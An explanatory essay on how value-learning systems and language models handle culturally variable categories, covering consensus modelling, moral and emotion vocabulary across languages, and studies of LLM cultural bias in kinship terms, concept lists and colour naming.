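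Suppose an auditor asks several people the same 40 yes/no questions of this kind, one about each relative, without knowing the right answers. The model gives each person a competence d, the probability that they know the community's answer to a question. If they don't know, they guess and are right half the time. Two people both know the answer with probability d₁d₂, and then they agree. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches the other person's answer half the time. The expected agreement is therefore

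agreement = d₁d₂ + (1 − d₁d₂)/2

Two people who each have a competence of 0.7 should agree on 74.5% of the questions (0.49 + 0.255). This assumes that they answer independently, that all questions are about equally difficult, and that guessers are as likely to say yes as no.

Rearranging the formula gives d₁d₂ = 2 × agreement − 1, so the auditor can work backwards from agreement to competence. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 81.5% of the questions, Ana and Carla on 72.5%, and Ben and Carla on 67.5%. The products of their competences are then 0.63, 0.45 and 0.35. Multiplying the two products that include Ana and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence:

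0.63 × 0.45 / 0.35 = 0.81

Ana's competence is 0.9, which makes Ben's 0.7 and Carla's 0.5. Nobody needed to know the right answer to any question.

The model then estimates the community's answers by giving more weight to more competent people. The vote of a person with competence d has a weight of ln((1 + d)/(1 − d)), which is 1.73 for a competence of 0.7 and 0.62 for a competence of 0.3. One person at 0.7 therefore outvotes two people at 0.3 who both disagree with that person.

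With three people, some set of competences will usually fit whatever the answers are, so testing for a shared scheme requires a larger group. The auditor makes a table of 2 × agreement − 1 for every pair of people and uses factor analysis to see how many separate patterns are needed to reproduce it. If everyone shares one scheme, a single pattern should be nearly enough. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the table it accounts for, and the usual rule of thumb is that the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second. Nobody should have a clearly negative competence.

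With 40 questions, the standard error of a 74.5% agreement rate is about 7 percentage points, so individual pairs are unreliable and the auditor needs many of them. A tendency to say yes can also inflate the competence estimates. Two people who know nothing but say yes 80% of the time will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions, and the formula would give each of them a competence of 0.6. Using the covariance between two people's answers instead of their agreement helps, because the covariance of independent guesses is zero on average, however often people say yes. This helps more than balancing the number of questions with likely "yes" and likely "no" answers, which doesn't remove the bias.

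The rule of thumb is also lenient. Suppose half of a group of 20 uses one scheme and half uses another, everyone has a competence of 0.7 in their own scheme, and the two schemes give the same answer to a share s of the questions. Ignoring sampling error, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is s/(1 − s). If the schemes agree on 80% of the questions, the eigenvalues are 7.84 and 1.96, a ratio of 4, and the group passes even though its halves disagree about a fifth of the relatives, which may include all the mother's brothers.

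Small minorities are even easier to miss. If 18 people share one scheme and two share another that matches it on only half the questions, as two unrelated answer keys would, the ratio is 9. The two people get a competence of zero in the model and their votes don't count, as if they had been guessing. But two guessers would agree with each other on about half the questions, and these two should agree on 74.5%. So before dropping the lowest scorers, the auditor should compare them with one another and ask them about the relatives they classify differently from everyone else.

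## How moral and emotional vocabulary differs between languages

Words like "fair", "respectful", "harmful" and "calm" are closer than colour words to what a value-learning system is meant to learn, but researchers can't point to fairness or calm as they can to a colour chip or an uncle. Instead, they describe acts, such as spitting in the street, and ask people which words apply. People may use two words for very different acts even when a dictionary lists the words as translations of each other.

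### "Immoral" and *bu daode*

In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) had about 600 students in five cities complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". The Chinese version used *bu daode*, the standard translation of "immoral", or a close variant. When the researchers checked this translation with 47 bilingual students, 46 gave or chose *bu daode*.

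The most common examples were stealing and harming others in Vancouver and Melbourne, and littering and spitting in Shanghai. How often people mentioned each of 46 kinds of act correlated at 0.89 between Vancouver and Melbourne, but at only 0.07 between Vancouver and Shanghai. The correlation between Shanghai and Beijing was 0.46, so answers also varied within China.

This was a production test, and people may not have mentioned murder simply because it didn't occur to them. In a second study, new participants saw 26 acts and labelled each one "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". These are the percentages who chose "immoral":

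| Act | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitting in the street | 11% | 42% | 70% |
| Swearing loudly in public | 16% | 35% | 75% |
| Being disrespectful to parents | 30% | 59% | 74% |
| Stealing | 83% | 72% | 56% |
| Killing a person | 81% | 75% | 42% |

The other 58% in Beijing called killing wrong but thought *bu daode* was not the best word for it, perhaps because they saw it as a matter for the law. The Hong Kong students read the same Chinese word and still answered quite differently, so the translation can't be the whole explanation.

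Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, asked some participants to list "immoral" acts and others to list "uncultured" acts. The ten acts Americans mentioned most often for each word had only stealing in common. The Lithuanian top tens shared three acts, and the Chinese top tens shared seven. Killing or murder appeared in 82% of the American lists of immoral acts and in one of the 57 Chinese lists.

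Dranseika and colleagues then tried two other Chinese words. Lists for *bu hefa* ("illegal") included killing, stealing, cheating and rape, as did the American list of immoral acts. Lists for *bu lunli*, which concerns relations between people, included adultery and neglect of one's duties to parents. Compared with these Chinese words, "immoral" looks like a merged category that covers some public misbehaviour, some betrayals within families and the worst crimes. A model that scores texts for "immorality" in Chinese would therefore give different results depending on which word its prompt used.

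### Words without exact equivalents

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka thinks that such mismatches are normal. In *On Folk Conceptions of Mind, Agency and Morality* (2006), she argues that every language has a word or word-like expression for about sixty concepts, including "good", "bad", "want" and "know", but not "morality". According to a review in the Australian Book Review, her book *English: Meaning and Culture* also argues that "right" and "wrong" are not universal and that most languages have no counterpart to "fair".

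In her account, people first spoke of "fair play", where "play" already implied a game with rules. Later, the idea of rules became part of "fair" itself, so English speakers could call competition or a price fair. Fairness in this sense depends on following a procedure that everyone accepts, whereas justice may depend on what people deserve. If two sisters toss a coin for their father's bowl, an English speaker can call the result fair even though one sister gets nothing. If a translator replaces "fair" with a word closer to "deserved", speakers of the other language may judge the result differently.

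Translators have trouble with the distinction between fairness and justice. A Swedish reader of Language Log's *No word for fair?* pointed out that a Swedish child who means "That's not fair!" would use the adjective *rättvist*, but the related noun *rättvisa* means "justice". The philosopher John Rawls's phrase "justice as fairness" was therefore hard to translate into Swedish, and his translator used a word for reasonableness in place of "fairness". The German version borrowed "fairness" from English.

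People can have a concept without a word for it. English has no native word for *Schadenfreude*, but English speakers still enjoy other people's failures. Economists have tested reactions to unequal splits with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Players in many countries turn down offers they consider too low. Average offers range from 26% to 48% of the money across cultural settings, but they also range from 28% to 44% among Americans alone when the procedure changes. The linguist Mark Liberman, who discusses these figures on Language Log, had seen no believable evidence that language affects how people play.

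Wierzbicka replies that nobody can prove an unnamed concept doesn't exist, so the burden of proof is on whoever says it does. That is reasonable, but behaviour can supply the evidence. Speakers of three languages sorted containers in much the same way despite naming them differently, and someone who keeps rejecting lopsided splits is clearly sensitive to something like unfairness.

The objection works against strong claims about what people can think, but value learning has a narrower problem. A language model has to name each feature, so a distinction that English expresses in one word probably has an advantage over one that takes a sentence. Even when a name sounds right in both languages, someone has to check borderline cases like the coin toss.

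### One word for grief and regret

Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2019) examined emotion vocabulary on a much larger scale by studying colexification, the use of one word for several concepts. For example, the Persian word *anduh* can refer to grief or regret, and *dard* in Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, can refer to grief or anxiety. The researchers counted such overlaps among 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages and drew a network for each of 20 language families. In each network, two emotions have a stronger link if more languages in the family use one word for both.

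*The Meaning of Emotion* (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, 2019) reports that a study of language families found both variation and a universal structure in how they link emotions. For example, Austronesian languages, such as Malay and Hawaiian, tended to link surprise with fear, while Tai-Kadai languages, such as Thai, tended to link it with hope and wanting. Families whose speakers lived near each other linked emotions in more similar ways, which could result from trade and migration as well as shared ancestry.

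The structure that language families shared depended mainly on whether an emotion is pleasant and how strongly it arouses the body. Few words cover both a pleasant and an unpleasant emotion, although some Austronesian languages use one word for love and pity. For a chatbot that learns how people want to be comforted, "pleasant" or "calming" may therefore be safer features than "relieves anxiety", since anxiety is grouped with fear in some families and with grief in others.

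This is only indirect evidence about what people feel or prefer, because people can use one word for two things without confusing them. English speakers use "funny" for both jokes and strange smells. A Persian speaker who uses one word for grief and regret may still want quite different letters after a death and after a mistake. The networks also pool the languages of a whole family, so an auditor can't use them to learn how speakers of one language use a word. Like the comparison of word meanings across 41 languages, they are most useful for choosing which words to test.

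### Whether morality is a separate domain

Languages could differ in their moral words while their speakers all recognised the same class of moral rules. In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel devised a test for such a class that doesn't use the word "moral". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, the researcher describes a misdeed and asks whether it is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, and whether it would be wrong elsewhere. Turiel counts a judgement as moral if the person says yes each time. By age four, most children treat hitting as wrong regardless of the rules but think a teacher could permit chewing gum in class. Turiel concluded that moral judgements concern harm, justice or rights.

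Richard Shweder and colleagues challenged this with a study of orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar. In one of their cases, an eldest son gets a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father dies. American participants saw nothing wrong with this, while Indian participants considered it a serious wrong and gave the answers that mark a moral rule. Turiel and colleagues replied that the Indian participants believed the son's meal would deny his father's soul salvation. On this view, both groups care about harm but disagree about what causes it.

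Jonathan Haidt asked people directly whether anyone was hurt in cases such as a family eating their dog after a car had killed it. People in Recife, a poorer Brazilian city, treated such acts as moral wrongs more often than people in Philadelphia, but social class made a bigger difference than city. Haidt also asked about punishment, which Turiel's school rejects as a test of moral judgment because people punish breaches of convention too. Two later studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues used questions closer to Turiel's and still found the moral pattern of answers for acts that participants called harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether Turiel's definition holds across cultures.

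A related study, *Moralization East and West*, used the same kind of test and found that Chinese participants strongly moralised uncultured behaviour, while American and Lithuanian participants did not. This makes it harder to dismiss the findings about *bu daode* as a quirk of translation, because the test's questions are about whether an act's wrongness depends on authority or place, not whether the word applies to it.

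In *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain* (2021), Levine, Rottman and colleagues let participants decide what counts as moral. They presented 50 rules, such as praying five times a day, most of which came from members of four religions. Participants said whether people should follow each rule and then whether that was "a moral judgment", on a scale from −3 to 3. A program grouped the rules that received similar answers to the second question.

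For secular and Jewish participants, the moral group contained the same eight rules, all about harm, justice or rights, such as not killing people for no reason and returning a lost wallet. For Mormon participants, it also contained seven of their own religion's rules. Muslim participants also treated their religious rules as moral, while Jewish participants mostly kept theirs in a separate, non-moral group. Hindu participants' answers formed no clear groups.

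Edouard Machery, one of Levine's co-authors, doubts that the moral domain is universal. In a passage that Dranseika and colleagues quote, he argues that if it were a basic feature of human thought, every language should have words for it, as every language does for good and bad. This argument also faces the objection that people can have a concept without having a word for it. The Hindu result is better evidence, but it comes from only 55 people. If half of them separated moral from non-moral matters in one way and half in another, the averages could hide a distinction that all of them make.

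A value learner may not need a definition of morality. "Moral" combines several questions that people answer separately in Turiel's test, including whether a rule protects someone from harm and whether permission would make breaking it acceptable. A feature list could include those questions instead of "moral", and it would then still describe the Mormon and Jewish participants.

### Moral concerns that most societies share

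These differences are easy to exaggerate because researchers often choose cases that highlight them. The Beijing students who wouldn't call killing *bu daode* still lived in a society that punishes murder severely. Buchtel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between Chinese and American ratings of how harmful the 26 acts were. Wierzbicka rejects a universal vocabulary of right and wrong, but she holds that people everywhere think people can do good and bad things.

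To look for shared moral concerns, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. Of 962 passages that evaluated one of these, 961 treated it as good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of strength.

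The agreement is impressive, but the researchers supplied the seven categories and outsiders wrote the descriptions. Like a selection test, the study can show that a concern is widespread, but not what a community would have listed itself. It also doesn't show how much each kind of behaviour matters compared with the others.

ProSocial World's *Do universal moral intuitions shape and constrain culturally prevalent moral norms* compares universal intuitions to anchors on the seabed and local norms to the buoys attached to them. On this view, the evidence is compatible with most of the differences above. People everywhere may value deference, but 58% of Chinese participants called it immoral not to give up a seat to an elderly passenger, compared with 15% of Americans. Even if nearly everyone approves of a feature such as "respectful", a model that proposes it could still measure it by the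 wrong acts for a given culture.

### Sorting the same acts by harm and by incivility

Kurt Gray and colleagues defend the influential universalist view that all moral judgements depend on perceived harm. If they are right, ratings of how "harmful" acts are should be enough to predict which acts people call immoral, provided that the same people give the ratings.

In a third study, Buchtel and colleagues had 128 Americans and 315 people in mainland China label the 26 acts as before and then rate how harmful and how uncivilised each one was. With the scales reversed so that 6 is the most harmful or uncivilised, Americans rated the acts they called immoral 1.65 points more harmful and 0.69 points more uncivilised than those they called merely wrong. For Chinese participants, the gaps were 0.36 points for harm and 0.84 for being uncivilised.

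Suppose that a learner tries to predict the percentage of Chinese participants who call an act immoral. If harm is its only feature, the straight line that best fits the 26 acts is

percentage = 34.4 + 5.37 × harm

and if incivility is its only feature, the best line is

percentage = −52.6 + 28.35 × incivility

Six of the acts show how the two lines differ. (Most rows of the ratings table in the researchers' manuscript carry the wrong act's name, so the ratings below are matched to acts by the percentages beside them.)

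| Act | Harmful | Uncivilised | Called immoral | Predicted from harm | Predicted from incivility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | 5.86 | 3.95 | 52% | 66% | 59% |
| Being disrespectful to parents | 4.61 | 4.48 | 76% | 59% | 74% |
| Swearing loudly in public | 3.57 | 4.64 | 68% | 54% | 79% |
| Spitting in the street | 3.49 | 4.50 | 70% | 53% | 75% |
| Littering | 3.33 | 4.32 | 64% | 52% | 70% |
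| Talking loudly in public | 2.79 | 3.90 | 44% | 49% | 58% |

With "harmful" as its only feature, the learner predicts far too little disapproval of spitting, swearing, littering and disrespect to parents, and too much use of the word for killing. Incivility gives a worse prediction for loud talking but much better predictions overall. Across all 26 acts, harm accounts for about 7% of the variation in the percentages and incivility for about 69%.

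Participants rated spitting as more harmful than loud talking and less harmful than killing, yet they called it immoral more often than either. More data would not help a learner whose only feature is harm, because it multiplies harm by one weight, and any positive or negative weight puts spitting between the other two.

These percentages measure how people use the word "immoral" or its translation, not how much they want to prevent an act. They don't show that Chinese participants object more to spitting than to murder. A system that learned from choices between whole situations would probably find a large weight on harm in both countries.

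If "uncivilised" were added to the feature list, somebody would still have to decide how uncivilised each act is. Americans gave killing their highest rating for incivility, 5.02, and spitting a below-average 3.32. Their ratings for the 26 acts correlated with the Chinese ratings at only 0.14. If a language model scored the feature as these Americans did, the feature would account for about 2% of the variation in what Chinese participants called immoral.

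## Testing the model's categories by what it chooses and what it lists

A language model that scores how uncivilised an act is may follow American usage, Chinese usage or something else. An auditor can find out by giving the model the questionnaires and sorting tasks that psychologists give to people, in more than one language, and comparing the answers. Researchers have done this several times since 2025, with conflicting results. Most of these studies used selection tests, in which a model rates statements or picks from a set of options. The language model in a robot such as FLEX, however, has to propose features such as "electronics" or "things my father gave me" without seeing them on a list.

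### The dispute over prompt language

MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes a 2025 study in which Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, in English and in Chinese. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and picked diagrams of overlapping circles to represent relationships with family or colleagues. They also judged whether someone's behaviour came from personality or circumstances, solved logic puzzles, and estimated how likely things were to change.

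Both models' answers were more interdependent (putting the group first) and holistic (paying attention to context) in Chinese, and more independent and analytic in English. The difference extended to practical advice. When asked to choose a slogan for an insurance company, GPT leaned towards one about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future" in English. English prompts telling the models to take the role of a Chinese person also moved their answers towards the Chinese pattern.

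Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that this evidence comes from only two models, early versions of GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, with 4 to 12 items per task. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new ones per experiment on similar themes. They tested eight models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Averaged over the models, prompt language made no significant difference in any of the four main experiments. It did affect a few models on particular tasks. The largest effect, about half a standard deviation, was on how Qwen3-30B rated the causes of behaviour.

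The wording of a prompt affected the models' answers far more than its language did. In the first experiment, the models estimated how likely a situation was to improve, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a remark that people often grow and change raised the average estimate by 0.165, about thirty times the difference between English and Chinese prompts.

Some of the agreement between languages may come from Sun and Wang's instructions. In their sample prompt, they tell the model to assume nothing about a character's cultural background and to give a neutral rating if the scenario lacks detail. In the experiment on causes of behaviour, they asked in both languages for the answers of an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues found that this kind of instruction makes English answers more like Chinese ones, so it would probably shrink the difference Sun and Wang were looking for.

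Sun and Wang also set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to 0, so the model gives its most likely answer nearly every time. If a model would otherwise pick the more group-minded of two answers 55% of the time in English and 95% of the time in Chinese, at temperature 0 it would pick that answer nearly every time in both languages, hiding the difference. This makes a finding of no difference less informative, though it can't explain the disagreement with Lu and colleagues, who, according to Sun and Wang, also used temperature 0.

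### Two opposite effects in one average

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, ran each task 100 times for every combination of model and language, using a temperature of 1 to let the answers vary. They used GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 for the text tasks. One text task was a triad test like the one Ji and colleagues gave to people, with items such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. A higher score means more pairing by relationship (seagull and sky) and less by category (seagull and dog).

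The average score was 7.10 with Chinese prompts and 7.04 with English ones (p = .741), which Hu and colleagues report as no effect of language. But they also give ERNIE's scores separately for each language, and GPT-4o's follow from the averages:

| Model | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |
| Average | 7.10 | 7.04 |

GPT-4o grouped things more by relationship when prompted in Chinese, as Lu and colleagues would have predicted, while ERNIE did so less, by almost the same amount. An auditor who relied on the average of the two models would tell the developer of a GPT-4o system that the prompt language doesn't affect how the system groups things, which is wrong for this task.

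Results on the other tasks were also mixed. Chinese prompts slightly raised the models' ratings of collective explanations for an employee's lateness, as studies of people would predict. But the models mentioned more objects in a picture when prompted in English, even though East Asian participants in the human studies mentioned more of the background. Some questions were useless for comparison because a model gave the highest possible answer every time. For example, ERNIE, prompted in English, gave the top rating to calm, pleasant feelings in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training that makes chatbots cheerful and helpful.

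Repeating a task 100 times also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A hundred answers about the same late employee give a precise estimate of how a model explains that employee's lateness, but little evidence of how it would explain a neighbour's rudeness.

### Telling a language effect from a wording effect

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of a model's apparent cultural position is noise. They gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values. Each model answered under 30 versions of the instructions, which combined three tones with ten ways of describing the respondent, and also answered one version ten times. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

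NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the spread of answers when the same prompt is repeated, σ_prompt is the spread across the 30 versions, and σ_culture is the spread between different models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs, including six of GPT-4o's ten. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative could move a model's position on a map of world cultures by as much as 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between countries.

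A high ratio means that a question can't reliably distinguish one model from another. The models can still have a cultural leaning, because a leaning they all shared would bring σ_culture close to zero and make the ratio very high. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map did land in the self-expression half, where most Western countries are.

The same reasoning applies to prompt language, since every translation is also a rewording. Suppose a model's average rating is 0.3 higher in Chinese than in English, but rewording the English question typically changes the rating by 0.4. Comparing one English version with one Chinese version then can't show that the language caused the difference. An auditor needs to test several wordings in each language and check whether the gap between languages is large compared with the spread within each one.

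The conflicting studies therefore show that Chinese prompts don't bring out Chinese habits of thought in every model. The prompts may still have an effect in a particular model on a particular task, and an auditor usually deals with a particular model. The studies also offer little evidence about which features a model would propose, because the questionnaires and triads supplied the categories.

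### "This plate" and "that plate"

A selection test is more useful when it has a good human comparison. In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) studied the words "this" and "that", which distinguish nearby things from distant ones. They collected 6,400 answers from 320 native speakers of English and Chinese. In one scene, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table, with a plate of fruit beside each of them and one in the middle. Ava says, "Eat that plate of fruit", and the participant, playing Ava, says which plates are left.

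In scenes like this, English speakers took "that" to mean the item beside the other person in 81.5% of their answers, rather than the one beside the speaker or the one in the middle. Chinese speakers took the equivalent word, *nà*, that way in only 52% of their answers, and took it to mean the item beside the speaker in 44.5%. The Chinese speakers were better at taking the other person's position. When Irie said "this plate", they picked the plate beside Irie in 86% of their answers, compared with 62.5% for the English speakers.

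Five models from 2025 did not reproduce this pattern. When Ava said "that plate", GPT-5.1 gave the usual human answer 30% of the time in English and 24% in Chinese. It more often answered that all three plates were left (40% and 46%), which almost no human chose. When the speaker added a pronoun, as in "that plate of yours", Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 34% to 80% on the English version, so it could work out which plate was gone and what remained when the reference was clear. Having to take that extra step may still explain part of the models' difficulty.

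Wang and colleagues conclude that the models show no cultural differences and default to English-centred reasoning, but their figures suggest that Claude's answers did depend on the language, though not in the way people's did. When Irie said "this plate", Claude gave the usual human answer 48% of the time in English and never in Chinese, where it mostly answered that only the plate beside Irie was left. A robot told "Put that cup away" could therefore behave differently in Chinese than in English without behaving more like a Chinese speaker.

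### Choosing a kinship term and producing one

Selection tests can also make a model look better prepared to propose features than it is. The clearest comparison comes from *Recognized but Not Produced* (Pardasani and Singh, September 2026), a benchmark that uses 25 family relationships for which Hindi, Tamil or Korean has a specific word. Hindi, for example, has separate terms for a father's elder brother (*tau*), a father's younger brother (*chacha*) and a mother's brother (*mama*), all of whom are "uncle" in English.

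In the production test, a model had to write a short birthday greeting or wedding invitation to a relative whom the English prompt described exactly, such as "my father's elder brother". Each model wrote both messages three times for each of 77 cells. A cell is one relationship in one language, with separate Korean cells where the term depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. In the selection test, the model saw four terms and picked the one for the same relationship. Pardasani and Singh ran the production test on five models with downloadable weights and the selection test on two of them:

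| Model | Picked the right term | Produced an accepted term |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | not tested | 72.29% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | not tested | 48.70% |
| Sarvam-M | not tested | 40.48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.67% | 36.00% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.92% | 24.24% |

(GPT-OSS-120B gave no usable selection answer in two cells, so both of its figures cover the other 75.)

GPT-OSS-120B did well enough on the selection test to suggest that it had nearly mastered these kinship terms, but when it wrote the message itself, it used an accepted term only about a third of the time. An auditor who ran only the selection test would have missed this gap. GLM-5.1's score shows that at least one language model can do the task.

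Several things besides missing categories contribute to the gap, including script. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all 162 of its Korean messages in the Latin alphabet, usually mixed with English explanations, so it scored zero in Korean production even though it had picked the right term in all 27 Korean cells. Without Korean, its scores are 66% for selection and 37% for production, and the gap falls from 54 percentage points to 29. GPT-OSS-120B always used the right script, so script doesn't explain its 55-point gap.

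Scoring is another possible source of error. A program marked a message correct if it contained an accepted spelling of the term anywhere, even in an explanation. It could also reject a valid regional or inflected form, and nobody checked a sample of the messages by hand. About 31% of the messages that passed also contained another kinship term from the list. Of those that failed, 52% contained a different kinship term, 27% were in the right script but had no term from the list, and most of the rest lacked the right script. Roughly half of the failed messages therefore seem to name the wrong relative, though some of these terms may have appeared for other reasons.

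The selection test was also fairly easy. In one Tamil question, the model had to find the word for a father's younger brother, and the other three options all referred to women. A model could get this right by knowing only which word refers to a man, without distinguishing a father's younger brother from his elder brother. GPT-OSS-120B still got it wrong, choosing the word for a husband's sister.

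Some of the errors are what merged categories would produce. GPT-OSS-120B addressed a mother's mother in Hindi as *dadiji*, the term for a father's mother, and called a sister's daughter by the word for a brother's daughter. On five pairs of relatives that differ only in the side of the family or the sex of the linking sibling, its accuracy in Hindi was 90 percentage points higher for the father's or brother's side. GLM-5.1's was only 3 points higher. In Korean, the average difference across all five models was 4 points. That is smaller than the 9-point difference in Tamil, where most of these pairs share a single word and there should be no real difference. The bias towards the father's side is therefore specific to certain models in Hindi.

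### When the prompt says only "uncle"

English speakers don't usually say "my father's elder brother", so Pardasani and Singh also ran prompts that gave only a general word such as "uncle" or "grandmother". A model could ask which uncle, offer several greetings, or silently choose one. This is the most interesting part of the benchmark for value learning, because a robot given a vague correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" has the same three options.

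The results don't show how often the models asked a question, gave a list or guessed, because the program only checked each response for one expected term and nobody classified the responses. Subtracting the totals for the exact prompts from the overall totals shows that 722 of the 2,190 responses to vague prompts, or 33%, contained the expected term. But a model that always wrote *chacha* for "uncle" in Hindi would be marked right when the expected relative was the father's younger brother and wrong for the four other kinds of uncle on the list. A model that sensibly asked which uncle was meant would usually be marked wrong. Pardasani and Singh leave these prompts out of their main results for this reason and recommend that future tests record which of the three a model does.

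Even the exact prompts require less of the model than proposing features does. The phrase "my father's elder brother" already indicates that the side of the family and relative age matter, so the model only has to supply the word. A planning assistant that proposes features for a wedding would have to come up with those distinctions without that hint.

### Listing kinds of things

In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) left more of the choice to the models. They asked 365 Italian speakers, about 30 per category, to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, pasta and chairs. They gave the same task to eight open models, mostly versions of Llama and Mistral from 2024. For dogs, the types that came to people most readily were the Labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. One model's top five contained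 three of these, plus the beagle and the husky.

Across all categories, only 24% of the items in the best model's top five were also in people's top five. But when the researchers showed the models ten types that people had listed for a category and asked them to choose that category from all 187, the models were right 84% to 98% of the time. The kinship benchmark showed a similar contrast, though the two tasks here differ more from each other. Choosing the category was also easier than it sounds, because many types contain the category's name, as "Christmas fir" does.

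The top-five overlap of only 24% is hard to judge because the study doesn't report how well one half of the Italian speakers predicted the other half's lists. If people agreed with each other on only 40%, the models would be much closer to them than the 24% makes them look. The scoring also counted singular and plural forms as different answers, which could have lowered the overlap.

When the models made mistakes, they often invented types from a familiar pattern, such as a candelabrum with 13 arms. Sometimes they listed more real types than people did. Llama-3.1-70B gave 26 kinds of orchid, while the Italian speakers' list had five. Too many categories can be as inconvenient for a preference learner as too few, because someone choosing flowers for a funeral may care whether they are white but not which species of orchid they are.

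### Naming colours without a list

In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) ran the classic naming task on six small models that can process images. Each model named each of 957 plain colours 100 times in its own words. The models differed in how finely they divided the colours. GLM-4.1V called a wide range of shades "blue", while Qwen2.5 separated them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue".

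All the models shared 21 colour terms in English and 22 in Chinese, but only 13 in Spanish, 9 in German, 8 in Russian, 7 in Italian and Portuguese, and 6 in French, Japanese and Korean. Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute this to training data dominated by English and Chinese, which may be part of the reason, but the counts don't show how many colours a model distinguishes in each language. The shared French list has no word for green, even though the models named green more often than any other colour in French. A term drops off the list if a single model fails to use it, so one model that is weak in French can make the whole group appear to lack the category. An auditor should look at the vocabulary of the specific model a system uses.

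The answers also depended on what was coloured. For plain squares, 55% of Qwen2.5's answers were terms that all the models shared, compared with about 90% for objects such as mugs and sofas in the same colours. A model that says "dark blue" in a colour-naming test may therefore say only "blue" when it describes a room, and a decorating robot that relied on the description would lose the distinction. Production tests should use the kind of scene that the real system will describe.

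### A tree with no roots

Stanford's *To explore AI bias, researchers pose a question* describes how Nava Haghighi, a doctoral student there, asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree and got a trunk and branches but no roots. She then mentioned that she was from Iran, and ChatGPT drew a tree in a desert with stereotyped Iranian patterns, still without roots. It drew roots only when she added that everything in the world is connected.

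*Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi et al., 2025) distinguishes values from "ontological assumptions", which are assumptions about what exists and where one thing ends and another begins. Which landscape or style of leaf an image of a tree favours is a question about values, while whether the roots, or the fungi that exchange minerals with them, belong to the tree is a question about ontology. This distinction is close to the one between weights and features.

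Haghighi and colleagues also put 14 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard. When they asked "What is a human?", some of the chatbots acknowledged that cultures disagree, but every definition described a biological individual. Bard described humans as "interconnected beings" only after a prompt to consider non-Western philosophies. The chatbots divided Western thought into individualist, humanist and rationalist schools but used single labels such as "African ontologies" for the thought of a whole continent. A developer who asks a model what its feature list has missed may therefore get only the name of a region, without any distinctions specific enough to turn into features.

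This was a small study of chatbots that newer models have long since replaced, and it had no human comparison. Many people would also leave out the roots if asked to draw a tree. One extra sentence in the prompt brought up the roots, so the study illustrates how a model can have a category available and still not offer it. For the same reason, it doesn't support Stanford's conclusion that current systems have no way to bring up such alternatives. Mentioning that the user was from Iran didn't help, so telling a system where its user comes from may be a poor substitute for telling it which distinctions the user makes.

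### Answers that people prefer to their own

Research on the morals of stories suggests that showing a model's list of categories to the people concerned is too weak a check for missing ones. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated summaries of 14 novels from different countries into 14 languages and had three people write down the moral of each story in each language. They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models do the same.

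On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, the morals that GPT-4o and Gemini wrote for stories were closer to people's morals than people's morals were to each other. Readers also preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison, even when the human moral came from someone who shared their language and region. But the two models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

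Culture accounts for little of this lack of variety, although Wu and Piper describe it as cultural flattening. The morals of two people who shared a language were barely more similar than those of two people who didn't. The difference was 0.011, on an average similarity of 0.42, and wasn't quite significant. Most of the variety that the models lacked was therefore variety between individuals. One model answering in 14 languages is more like a single person who speaks 14 languages than like 14 strangers. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) likewise finds that training models to follow instructions makes them settle on a few answers to questions that have many valid ones.

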